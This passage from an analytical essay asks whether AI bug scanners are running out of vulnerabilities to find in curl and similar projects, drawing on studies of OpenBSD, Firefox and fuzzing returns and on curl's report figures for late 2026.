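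Even if the supply of bugs never runs out, AI scanners weaken the argument that fixing one flaw among a great many achieves little. That argument depends on attackers not finding the same flaw. But curl and the Linux kernel now regularly get several reports of the same flaw within days, so an attacker could plausibly find it too, and fixing it stops them from using it.

Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, found a more hopeful result for the operating system OpenBSD. They followed the code through fifteen versions over seven and a half years and separated the lines in the first version from those added or changed later. The original lines made up 61% of the code at the end, and 62% of the reported vulnerabilities had been there from the start. People reported these original flaws less and less often, so the supply seemed to be shrinking, but it took at least 2.6 years to find half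 of them. According to a note on Ozment (2005), *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, the larger data set shows the decline starting later and proceeding more slowly than that paper had predicted.

In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the study to 22 years of OpenBSD and added nine years of Firefox, up to 2020. They found that both became more secure over time, although today's developers don't necessarily write safer code.

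Then AI models searched both programs. In OpenBSD, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw, which must have been there for most of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied. One of the Firefox bugs that Mozilla has described is 20 years old, so it was present throughout the nine years that Shi and colleagues examined. The declines in both studies were probably real, but they were in what people could find with the methods they had. A better method can find flaws that were not counted in the earlier figures.

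Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how quickly a single method stops finding new bugs. They ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, for more than four years of processor time in total. They simulated doubling the number of machines by halving the recorded times, as if the same run had gone twice as fast, so they didn't need a huge number of machines.

They found that twice as many machines find the same bugs in half the time. Finding additional bugs in the same time is far more expensive, because each new one may require doubling the number of machines again. If a doubling yields one more bug, then

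extra bugs = log₂(*N*)

where *N* is the number of machines compared with the starting number. Three extra bugs need eight times as many machines, and ten need 1,024 times as many. The easy bugs turn up almost at once, and the ones that remain are rarer and rarer.

This result assumes that the fuzzer stays the same, but AI scanners keep changing. More runs of one model probably do bring diminishing returns. At curl, Rogers's first list led to proportionally more fixes than the findings that followed, and by August Mythos had stopped finding anything. But a new model or a better-designed system can find flaws that the old one would practically never have found. Aisle had 29 reports for curl the day after Stenberg said that the other tools had found nothing more. Aisle's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* argues more generally that each improvement exposes another set of hard-to-find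 flaws and that the industry is "nowhere near the saturation point". Aisle sells scans, so it has an interest in this claim, but its results at curl support it so far.

According to the same research, once a project has fixed every flaw that a particular tool finds easily, an attacker with the same tool needs far more computing power to find another. A project can therefore benefit without eliminating every bug, as long as it gets access to each better tool before attackers do and has enough people to fix what the tool finds.

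### The signs in late 2026

The October release's record 24 vulnerabilities came after a year of AI scans by several companies, so the supply of bugs is probably not close to running out. But most of the 24 came from Aisle's full audit, so the record partly reflects an unusually thorough search, and curl can't have many more first audits of that kind.

In the week to 21 November, the team received eight reports and confirmed none as vulnerabilities. That proves very little, because if each report has a 15% chance of being a vulnerability, eight reports will include none about 27% of the time by chance. The team had also just raised its standard for LOW severity, which makes such weeks more common.

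Anthropic's second OSS Scanner batch contained 25 findings, all supposedly LOW, compared with 45 a month earlier. At the first batch's confirmed rate, about three of the 25 would be vulnerabilities. Nobody has assessed them yet, but doing so may help show whether the supply of bugs is running out. The drop might mean that the scanner is running out of things to find in curl. But if most of the 25 are in code that hasn't changed since the first scan, that scan missed them, and more scans will probably find others.

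The best sign of progress is how trivial the findings have become. In his letter of 21 November, Stenberg described a growing number of AI-assisted bug reports about problems that "never hurt anyone" and that no user had ever run into. He added that fixing them at least ensures that nobody ever will. If scanners had missed many serious flaws, it would be odd for them to keep finding so many harmless ones. The HIGH flaw shows that they can still miss a serious one, but it was in fairly new code, so it may be a better example of developers adding flaws than of old ones remaining.

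Few people have predicted when the flood will end. In April, Stenberg passed on somebody's suggestion that findings might level off "within a few years", as with fuzzing, and Tarreau also expected a few difficult years at the kernel. When Stenberg announced the July break in *curl summer of bliss*, he didn't think the flood was over. In October he expected no decrease for several months. In his slides from that month, he predicted that the load would increase further and that "eventually the wave probably slows down". He also asked whether the tools would improve by another 10%, 100% or 1,000%, and when the flood ends depends mostly on how much they improve.

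The number of reports may also stay high after vulnerabilities become scarce. In 2025, people sent curl 181 vulnerability reports and only about 5% were right, so many people send reports without having found a real flaw. If vulnerabilities do become scarce, the confirmed rate will probably fall before the number of reports does, and for a while the team will read just as many reports to find fewer vulnerabilities.
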